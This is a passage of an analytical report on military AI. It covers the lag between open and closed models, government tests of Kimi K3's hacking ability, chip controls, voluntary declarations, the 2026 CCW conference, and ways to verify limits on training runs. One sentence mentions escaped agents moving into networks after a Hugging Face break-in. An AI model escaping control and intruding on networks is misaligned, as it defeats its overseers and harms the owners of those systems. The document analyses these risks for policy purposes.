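If open-weight models soon match closed ones, a ban on access to a closed model can only delay an adversary. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months. In January 2026 Epoch estimated that Chinese models, the best of which are mostly open, had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a more recent figure of six and a half months for the same comparison. These estimates average over many tests, and the gap for a particular military task could be larger or smaller.

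The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results. In one test, the models had to exploit recent flaws in the software that runs programs inside web browsers. In another, they had to break into a simulated company network with weak defences.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
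|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chooses, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed in the network break-in, out of 32 | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete break-ins, out of ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

Kimi K3 was far behind at exploiting browser flaws. It was closer in the network test than the last row suggests, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent, about the same as for a single attempt by the strongest closed model. However, one success in ten is weak evidence of the true rate, and a real company might notice the failed attempts. The testers also ran the closed models without their usual safeguards, so customers would get less help from those models with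 such attacks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting them.

Anyone who has Kimi K3's weights still needs hardware to run them. The weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which is more than two servers with eight H100s each can hold in memory. Running one copy therefore takes three servers, and running 1,000 copies would take 24,000 chips. Chip controls can limit how many copies an adversary runs at once, even after the weights are public.

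If a closed model can find a type of software flaw that open models will be able to find in six months, a perfect ban on hostile access would give defenders at most six months to repair the flaws. If state operators get in through resellers or stolen accounts after two months, defenders have only two. The order against Fable and Mythos lasted 18 days, and for the first 14 it also kept defenders from using the models. Lutnick's second letter improved on this by letting organisations that run critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 while the wider restriction continued. But a delay helps little if these organisations can't install the repairs in time, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

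The lag could also change. If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, better defences against it at American companies would lengthen the lag. The developers might also stop publishing their best models, for commercial reasons or because Beijing tells them to. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that Beijing might give that order if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

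## Norms on military AI

Norms on military AI are meant to restrain a rival that already has the technology, whereas controls on chips and models are meant to prevent or at least delay a rival from getting it. No court or police force can make China, Russia or the United States obey a rule on military AI, so a norm restrains them only if their leaders expect to lose more than they gain by breaking it.

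### Why a state might keep to a norm

Fear of retaliation is one reason states observe such norms. Germany and Britain both held large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, but neither used it against the other on the battlefield, largely because each expected retaliation. Japan did use gas against Chinese forces, who could not respond in kind. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas in war, had no means of punishing violators, but it set a clear rule that both sides recognised. A rule that only limited the use of gas would have led to constant disputes over what was allowed.

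A rule that a human must decide on any nuclear launch is equally clear, but outsiders would find a breach much harder to see. A duty to exercise "appropriate" human judgement is vaguer, so a government can't easily tell when its rival has broken it. Clear rules also help governments that would hold back if they expected their rival to, because each knows what the other has promised.

Reputation matters most to states that need something from others. A government known for breaking its word may find it harder to buy arms, obtain intelligence or persuade others to believe its next promise. After invading Ukraine, Russia had already lost much of what it could lose through Western disapproval. A breach also doesn't damage a state's reputation if nobody can attribute it.

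Allies can also set conditions on the weapons they host. Britain joined the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. The United States did not join, but it removed its stocks from British territory, and by the end of 2010 the British government had announced that no foreign stocks remained there. An ally could similarly refuse to host a weapon that chooses its own targets, though it would need to know what the weapon's software does.

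Most soldiers follow orders, manuals and drills without weighing up international norms, so a norm has more effect once an army has written it into those documents and drills. If an army requires that crews be able to stop a drone in flight, engineers build that function and crews practise using it. A commander who wants to do without it has to get the requirement changed, and lawyers may object. But ministers can change requirements, as Hegseth's campaign against procedural barriers shows.

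Domestic politics can restrain a government before any treaty exists. The US Congress halted exports of anti-personnel landmines in 1992, five years before other states agreed to ban them. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to protect human judgement and accountability in military AI, but neither has passed (Frudd 2026, in *Bessent*). China and Russia have no independent legislature that could impose such a rule on their armies, so domestic politics restrains them less.

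### What existing law requires

The law of armed conflict already applies to AI. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. These duties are part of customary law, so they bind every state, including those that oppose new rules on AI.

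Suppose an army sends a drone to search a five-kilometre stretch of front for two hours and attack any enemy soldiers it finds. The commander must have good reason to believe that the drone can tell soldiers from farmers and will not attack anyone who is wounded or surrendering, and must not expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. If the attack meets these conditions, existing law permits it even though no person approves each target.

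The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people, however accurate they are, and those whose behaviour users cannot predict. The treaty would restrict all other autonomous weapons. Users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where, according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

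A new commitment therefore matters most where it forbids something that existing law allows. Many of the AI texts that states have agreed so far mainly restate the law or describe good practice. These can still help, for example by leading an army to test its software more thoroughly, but they do not require any state to give up a weapon.

### Voluntary declarations

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. States that endorse it say they will review AI weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and train staff not to trust software too readily. They should also test systems throughout their service life and be able to switch off one that behaves unexpectedly. The February version included human control over decisions to use nuclear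 weapons, but the November version left this out.

The declaration is not legally binding. A second series of texts came from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started.

| Text | Main content | Supporters | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Legal review, senior oversight, training, testing and the ability to switch systems off | 58 states by late 2024, including the United States | China and Russia |
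| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Responsible use in line with international law, and further discussion | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia, which the hosts did not invite |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | More detailed principles, including human control over nuclear decisions | More than 60 states, including the United States | China |
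| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Ways to put the earlier principles into practice | 35 of 85 participating states | The United States and China |

The 2026 text drew on a report by an expert commission that advised the summits. According to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, the commission wanted human responsibility at every stage from design to use, a permanent international dialogue, and a ban on AI authorising nuclear strikes.

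China did not endorse the Seoul text in September 2024, but two months later Xi affirmed human control over nuclear use in a statement with Biden. This suggests that China had concerns beyond the text's wording on human control. Beijing may have disliked other parts of the text, or preferred to make the promise directly to Washington rather than at a summit run by American allies.

The United States supported the 2023 and 2024 texts but declined to endorse the 2026 one, after a new administration made speed its priority. None of these texts requires a state to give notice before it stops following them, so a 2023 endorsement is weak evidence of how an army behaves three years later.

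Some diplomats hope that voluntary texts will attract powers that would reject a treaty. The REAIM summits attracted such powers at first, but neither the United States nor China supported the third summit's text, which had only a little over half as many supporters as the second's. Some smaller states may have withheld their support because the United States did.

### What the United States and China have told each other

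Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the official Chinese account included the same point. They also spoke of developing military AI prudently and responsibly, but did not name any use they would give up.

The statement set out no definition, timetable or method of verification. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not clearly cover the software that warns of an attack or recommends a response. A president with six minutes to act on an AI system's warning still makes the decision but may not have time to question the warning. Even so, this norm has better prospects than most, because neither government has an obvious reason to let software launch its nuclear weapons and each would be in danger if the other did.

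After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to a regular AI dialogue. The American announcement, reported in Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), also included a channel for discussing AI incidents. The channel could be useful in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, if one government could use it to warn another that escaped agents were heading into its networks. By 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced the launch of the dialogue, according to *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency.

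Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

An agreement that requires people to take part in every military decision would prohibit a drone that picks out a truck by itself, but one that covers only major actions may allow it, particularly if a general who ordered the offensive counts as the human involved. Later in the interview, Bessent used the narrower version, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

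The Chinese account is more general. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) relays a report by the state news agency Xinhua that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control. The article does not mention an agreement on military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

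Trump told reporters that he and Xi would put "joint guardrails" in place, Frudd reports. At the summit, he had said that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two positions are consistent if he will accept limits he negotiates with Xi but not limits other countries vote on. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* adds that the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December, which would give them an early chance to put the understanding in writing.

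### The votes before the Geneva conference

Most other governments have put their effort into the UN. On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging CCW members to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. China abstained, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

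The committee held this vote, although Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes it to the General Assembly. The full Assembly votes on the committee's drafts separately, usually in December.

Three earlier votes provide context for the result. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* gives the 2023 figures, the United Nations gives the full Assembly's 2024 figures, and Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) gives the 2025 figures.

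| Vote | What the resolution asked for | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | A report on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, 2024 | Consultations in New York | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, 2025 | Completion of the experts' text, with a view to negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| First Committee, 2026 | Negotiations on an instrument | 163 | 5 | 9 |

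Support has stayed about the same while the requests have become more demanding, but the opponents have changed. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution and against the 2026 one. India opposed the 2023 resolution but was not among the five opponents in 2026.

Voting for a resolution commits a government to very little. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted just over 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. That count is a better measure of support for a treaty than the 163 votes for the resolution, though more states may have joined since.

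States have been just as willing to discuss other military uses of AI. The United Nations reported that in 2024 the First Committee voted 165 to 2, with six abstentions, for a resolution on military AI that asked for views on areas other than autonomous weapons. Russia and North Korea voted against it. The resolution called for voluntary cooperation and the exchange of good practices, but did not require any army to change its plans.

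### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's members review the convention every five years, and their 2021 conference ended without a conclusive agreement on autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. In 2023 the members told a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). The experts could therefore discuss what an agreement might contain without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

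States at the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls it "significantly watered down" but notes that a record number of states supported negotiations. The adopted report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator intervening. It excludes cases in which the people who plan or carry out the attack choose the specific target and the timing.

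The elements include a responsible chain of human command, suitable limits on the types of target and where and how long a weapon operates, and the ability to stop or disable it where feasible. States should also guard against bias in data and people's tendency to trust machines too much. Responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to the machine. In a paper for the conference, the ICRC objected that the experts had confirmed general principles of existing law but had failed to agree on what to ban or restrict. The elements would allow the drone that hunts soldiers for two hours if its commander set suitable limits.

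The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and was due to end on the 20th. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked the 128 member states to move towards a legally binding instrument with clear prohibitions. Two proposals submitted beforehand show how widely members disagreed. On 4 November the United States argued for a non-binding document, which states could put into effect without waiting for ratification and revise as technology changed. It said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous functions, used properly, could reduce the danger to civilians. On 13 November Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for treaty negotiations with a deadline.

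A treaty under the CCW would be a protocol, which binds only the states that join it. Another proposal, circulated at the conference, was also for a protocol but allowed more time.

| | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six others | New protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting of members | 25 days in 2027 |
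| Proposal at the conference | New protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | Instrument of undecided legal nature | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

Negotiators announced a deal on 21 November, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Under the deal, experts are to develop an instrument by consensus that sets out how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. They will also consider whether the law needs further development. Their report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The experts will meet in Geneva from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027.

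The members settled on the word "develop" in the decision because some delegations objected to "negotiate", as the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Thöni and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, both called the outcome a "significant achievement", Anews reports, and Nakamitsu said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC said members had missed an opportunity.

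Both judgements are fair. The experts must now write an instrument, where before they only had to list what one might contain, and they must give an answer on its legal status by 2028. But they must reach that answer by consensus, so any government that opposed a treaty mandate in November can also block a recommendation for a treaty in two years, without giving a reason.

### Who prevented a treaty mandate

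Reports of the conference differ on who was responsible. Stanciuc, relying on reports by Politico and NPR, writes that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. The members then held informal talks to get around Russia's veto. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules.

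The conference's final document records that members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and could not formally review how the convention was working, but it doesn't name the objectors. The clearest public evidence concerns the United States, because it argued for a non-binding text in its own paper. The United States and Russia had also voted against negotiations in October.

The evidence on the American allies is weaker. Of the five the diplomats named, only Israel had voted against the October resolution. Japan had told the UN in 2024 that it wanted effective rules, not legally binding provisions, which fits what the diplomats said. For Britain, South Korea and Turkey, the diplomats' account is almost the only evidence. France and Germany also wanted less than a full treaty mandate. France proposed a document with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany supported an "international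 instrument".

Under a consensus rule, more than one state may have blocked the treaty. If both the United States and Russia were determined to refuse, persuading only one of them would not have been enough. The states that wanted a treaty also softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

The opponents could have let a treaty go ahead without joining it, and it would not have legally bound them. Their resistance suggests that they expected it to affect them anyway, through pressure from allies and voters or through its influence on customary law. They may also have wanted to keep their options open, but they would not have needed to oppose the treaty for that reason if treaties had no effect on outsiders.

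### Landmines and cluster munitions

Two earlier weapons bans show what can happen when major powers stay out. The more successful is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which the United States, China and Russia never joined. Such a mine is a crude autonomous weapon, because it explodes when someone steps near it, without anybody deciding to attack that person.

Even so, the United States changed its behaviour. It has not used these mines since the 1991 Gulf War, apart from a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002, and it stopped producing them in 1997. Treaty members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. In most years of the 2010s, Landmine Monitor, an annual survey by campaigners, found only a few governments still laying mines, such as those of Myanmar and Syria. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants of war fell from about 25 a day in 1999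 to nine a day in 2013.

The treaty was not the only cause. Several heavily mined countries were at peace by 2013, and teams had cleared much of the land. The American export ban came before the treaty, so some of the pressure on Washington was domestic. But the American army had prepared for decades to use mines and then used almost none in its long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which is hard to explain if the campaign against mines had no effect.

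The norm against anti-personnel mines weakened when a major land war returned to Europe. Russia has laid the mines on a large scale in Ukraine, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to supply them to Ukraine. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, decided in 2025 to leave the treaty banning the mines. Swissinfo cites these withdrawals as a setback for humanitarian disarmament.

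The 2008 ban on cluster munitions failed to restrain states that did not join it. The United States, Russia, China and Ukraine all stayed out. Syrian government forces used cluster munitions repeatedly from 2012, and a Saudi-led coalition used them in Yemen. Russia has used them heavily in Ukraine since February 2022, and Ukraine has used them too. Campaigners recorded more than 1,100 people killed or injured by cluster munitions worldwide in 2022, the most since they began annual reports in 2010.

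In July 2023 the United States began sending cluster shells to Ukraine, which was running short of ordinary ammunition. Some passed through American bases in Germany, which did not stop them even though it belongs to the treaty banning them. Britain's success in getting American stocks removed in peacetime therefore did not show how an ally would act during a war. Lithuania left the treaty in March 2025. Yet no member is confirmed to have used cluster munitions since states adopted the treaty, and members have destroyed nearly all the stocks they declared.

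Members of the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions mostly kept their promises, and states outside the treaties avoided using the weapons while they had little need of them. The United States could manage without mines in Afghanistan because it had aircraft and sensors, but Ukraine had few substitutes for cluster shells in 2023. Autonomous drones are similarly hard to replace, since Russia and Ukraine already rely on some onboard autonomy to defeat jamming. Promising to keep humans in control of nuclear launches is more like forgoing mines in Afghanistan, because a government gives up little by doing so.

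Violations of a norm on AI weapons would be harder to prove than violations of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Investigators can photograph a mine or a bomblet as proof that somebody used a banned weapon. Drone wreckage rarely shows whether software chose the target, so concerns about reputation and reciprocity do less to deter violations.

### A treaty without the great powers

States that want binding rules could negotiate them without waiting for consensus. The cluster munitions treaty began this way, after CCW members failed in 2006 to agree on negotiations. *2008 Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions* (Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, 2008) lists the conferences held in Lima, Vienna, Wellington and finally Dublin after a declaration in Oslo. The Dublin negotiations came only a year after the Lima meeting, whereas CCW members have been discussing autonomous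 weapons for more than a decade.

A treaty among willing states could include the bans that the experts left out. It could forbid members from helping anyone use the weapons, which would affect suppliers of parts, hosts of foreign bases and partners in joint operations. Stop Killer Robots has long doubted that the CCW can reach consensus on bold action. Hiebert argues that middle powers should agree on a code of conduct now and preserve it until the great powers see its value. The mine treaty offers some support for this, since American practice moved towards it although the United States never joined.

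The countries most exposed to attack have the strongest reason to object to a ban on autonomous weapons. If Japan gave up these weapons while China, North Korea and Russia kept them, it would accept a limit that none of its likely opponents shared. Finland left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines for much the same reason. A treaty joined mostly by states with no autonomous weapons and no dangerous neighbours would be easy to conclude but would restrain very little.

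Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, raised a different objection in February 2026. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, he warned that UN negotiations risk becoming "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities" (quoted by Hiebert). Diplomats are concentrating on risks and constraints while armies hurry to adopt the technology. If the drafters don't understand how soldiers use these weapons, they may write rules that no army at war could follow.

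Events since then support his description. The September elements and the November mandate came in the same months that the United States announced its Autonomous Warfare Command and drone fighting was routine in Ukraine. But this gap between diplomacy and military practice doesn't show that voluntary texts, which officials like Horowitz helped to promote, would do better. The REAIM summits were designed to stay close to military practice, and the United States and China still declined the latest text.

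His objection is more useful for deciding which rules to write. A rule that every drone must keep a radio link to its pilot would fail in Ukraine because of jamming. A limit on the area, duration and types of target works without a link, because the commander sets it before launch. The experts already included such limits in their September elements and could make them more precise when they meet in March.

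## Verifying limits on AI

How well verification works depends on what an agreement limits. A commander can limit where a drone searches and what it attacks before launching it, but a rival government can't see those limits. The rival government has a much better chance of seeing a large training run.

| What the agreement limits | What an inspector could observe | What a cheater could hide |
|---|---|---|
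| Large training runs | Data centres, their power use and the records of what their chips did | A run at a secret site, or one that the operator recorded as ordinary work |
| Stocks of advanced chips | New chips leaving the few factories that make them, and chips in declared buildings | Chips bought before the count began, or smuggled since |
| The traits of a weapon | Size, range, payload and visible sensors | The software that chooses targets |
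| The use of a weapon | Behaviour in the open, and wreckage and victims afterwards | Whether a person approved the attack |

Training runs give inspectors the most to look at, and most detailed proposals concentrate on them.

### Checking a limit on training runs

Suppose states A and B agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. This limit is invented, but four of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) set strict limits between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The steps below broadly follow *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI.

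Each state begins by declaring its data centres and the number and type of AI chips in each. Even a false declaration is useful, because omitting a data centre breaks the agreement regardless of what the centre is used for. The United States and Russia exchanged similar lists of missiles and bombers under New START, a nuclear arms treaty that expired in February 2026.

Inspectors then visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if governments granted access. An agency could also register each new chip at the factory and follow it to a declared site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible because the industry depends on so few companies. For example, only three make high-bandwidth memory. The agency would need access to Chinese factories too, since Huawei's chips don't come from TSMC.

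Chips already sold are harder to find. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave about a million unaccounted for. If each were as powerful as an H100, they could simultaneously carry out six of the 90-day training runs described earlier, though one owner is unlikely to hold them all.

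The next step is to look for undeclared sites. Satellite images can show how a building gets rid of heat, though not the chips inside it. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

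Electricity records can help inspectors identify data centres, because data centres draw nearly constant power day and night, while most offices and shops don't. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw nearly constant power, and the inspected state's power companies would have to hand their records to another state's inspectors.

These detection limits matter because a small site can still break the agreement if it has enough time. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second each, 10,000 hidden chips would reach the limit in

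10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 290 days. With 100,000 chips it would take 29 days. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state tried to conceal them, although hiding the largest would be difficult. They also caution that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. Satellites alone therefore can't enforce this limit. Tracking chips from the factory is a necessary complement, since it makes a secret site hard to fill.

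### Checking the records of a declared data centre

A declared data centre could also break the agreement. One with 100,000 chips can perform about 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, more than twelve times the limit of 10²⁶. Its operator would have to log what each chip did and show that too little unexplained chip time remained for a forbidden run, a method Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. In this example, the operator would have to account for about 92 per cent of the year's chip time, because the other 8 per cent would be enough for a run that reached the limit.

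To test the log, inspectors repeat parts of it. During training, the operator saves copies of the weights at intervals. An inspector takes one copy, trains it on the data that the log lists for the next interval, and compares the result with the next saved copy. A few checks can go a long way. A forbidden run would need at least 8 per cent of the chip time, so the operator would have to falsify at least that share of the log. If inspectors choose the pieces at random and every check of a false piece exposes it, *n* checks catch the operator with probability

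1 − 0.92ⁿ.

Four checks give a 28 per cent chance of detecting cheating, which would be just enough to deter it in the earlier two-state game with a penalty of 4. Thirty checks raise the chance to 92 per cent.

A real operator would try to defeat these checks. It might design data and code that reproduce the recorded result even though the chips were doing something else. Small differences from the recorded result are also hard to interpret, because AI chips don't always produce the same numbers twice. And if the chips do more useful work per second than inspectors assume, the operator has spare computing capacity that never appears in the log. Inspectors could compare the log with power meter readings, but researchers have not yet shown that this works against a government determined to cheat.

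The inspectors also need somewhere to repeat the work. A won't put its model and data on computers that B controls, and B won't believe a result from A's computers. They would need a small set of computers that both sides guard and trust and that leaks nothing to either, but nobody appears to have built one.

If doubts remain, inspectors need the right to enter a site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members this right at any facility in any member state, and the host may not refuse. But Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that no state has ever used it. Nobody therefore knows whether a major power would let inspectors in.

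| Step | What exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Declare data centres | Similar exchanges of data in nuclear treaties | A duty on rival states to declare AI data centres to each other |
| Count and follow chips | Inspectors, cameras and some location software | An international register of chips |
| Look for hidden sites | Satellites, spies and informants | Access to a rival's electricity records |
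| Check records of computation | Operators' own logs and power meters | Computers that both sides trust, and checks that withstand a state's attempts to cheat |
| Inspect on site | Inspection rights in nuclear and chemical treaties | Any such right for AI |

Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research and development. They argue that access can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors could be stationed in a data centre until chips with built-in reporting are ready. This makes an early agreement technically possible but politically harder, because the methods that are ready now are also the most intrusive.

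### Hardware that reports its own use

Some AI chips already have features that could support verification. With secure boot, a chip starts only if its basic software carries an approved digital signature. With confidential computing, the chip encrypts the data it is working on and can issue a signed statement of which code it is running. Cloud companies use these features to protect customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper largely by RAND researchers, explains how states might use these features to check what a data centre is running without seeing the model.

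A rival might not believe the chip's report. Beijing could suspect that Nvidia's chips contain hidden functions that send information to Washington. Washington would worry that a laboratory in China could extract a chip's secret key and forge its reports. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

A separate device would avoid some of these problems, because engineers from both sides could examine it before anyone installed it. One design puts a secure processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tries to open it. The processor could save samples of the chip's memory for comparison with the log. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

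*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device on the link between a whole data centre and the outside world, which would copy and process the traffic so that inspectors could check it later. Since everything that enters or leaves uses this link, a few devices might replace thousands of separate ones. But a training run can continue for weeks without outside traffic, so inspectors would also need to know what was already on the machines when they installed the device.

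A cruder method limits the speed of connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips that communicate quickly with one another but slowly with everything else. Such a group can run a model that answers users' questions, but it can't contribute efficiently to a large training run, because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates to its weights.

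For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, each exchange of updates is 200 gigabytes. Sending that over an outside link of 100 megabits a second would take about 4.4 hours, so a training run with 50,000 exchanges would need about 25 years for communication alone. The same link could carry about three million tokens of text a second, far more than the group needs to serve its users. An inspector could check the cables without seeing any code.

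This method has one serious weakness. Researchers are developing ways to train a model at widely separated sites by compressing the updates or sending them less often. If such a technique reduced the traffic a hundredfold, the 25 years would fall to about three months. The technique would also make the earlier search for hidden sites harder, because A could divide a forbidden run among many small buildings.

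### Weapons that change with a software update

A drone needs none of this infrastructure. Suppose A and B also agree that an operator must choose every target their armed drones attack. On Monday, B's inspectors examine 500 of A's drones and find software that waits for an operator to choose a target. On Tuesday, A installs software that chooses targets itself. The update takes minutes and leaves the drones' cameras, chips and explosives unchanged.

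*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and SS-25, that inspectors could not tell apart from the outside. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25. Because the missiles had different arrangements of warheads, inspectors could identify them by measuring the neutrons they gave off. This measurement was reliable because a warhead's neutron emissions can't change overnight. Nobody has an equally reliable way to measure what a piece of AI software will do. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models have not yet found a test that experts generally accept as conclusive.

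In 2023, Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, gave three reasons why treaties will have difficulty controlling AI. (Paul Scharre had earlier led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons.)

AI is a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses, so many governments would have to agree on a rule. A ban on all military AI would be about as impractical as a ban on electricity in war. AI is also an emerging technology, and states are bad at predicting how armies will use one. Before the First World War, they banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but in 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters on the ground. Compliance is also hard to verify because an outsider can't see what software does.

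Lamberth and Scharre suggest four ways around the verification problem. Each would work for some weapons and fail for others.

Inspectors could examine the software itself. To deal with updates, they could install a device that alerts them to any change, or require the army to put the approved program in memory that can't be rewritten. But if A installs an ordinary improvement during a crisis, B may take the alert as proof of cheating. Unchangeable software would be worse for A's army in a war like the one in Ukraine, where the enemy keeps changing how it jams drones.

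An agreement could limit physical traits, for instance by banning all small armed drones, whether or not they choose their own targets. Several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile in this way, because inspectors could see a missile much more easily than they could tell what was inside it. A ban on small armed drones would be fairly easy to verify, but Russia and Ukraine depend on these weapons, and other armies have watched them do so. This fits Lamberth and Scharre's conclusion from history that arms control works best for weapons that states don't value highly.

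States could regulate behaviour that others can see, such as how close an armed robot ship may come to another country's vessels. A ship that came too close would break the rule whatever program it was running. This approach can't cover what happens inside a command post, so a promise that people will control the use of nuclear weapons, like the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, depends mostly on trusting each government to keep it.

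Lamberth and Scharre's last option is to control computing hardware. Like export controls on chips, this can restrain large training runs but does little about drones.

### What inspection gives away

Governments may refuse an inspection even if it would work technically. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is the need for monitoring. Monitoring must reveal enough about a state's weapons to show compliance, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. When no arrangement does both, states build weapons even though an agreement would cost them less.

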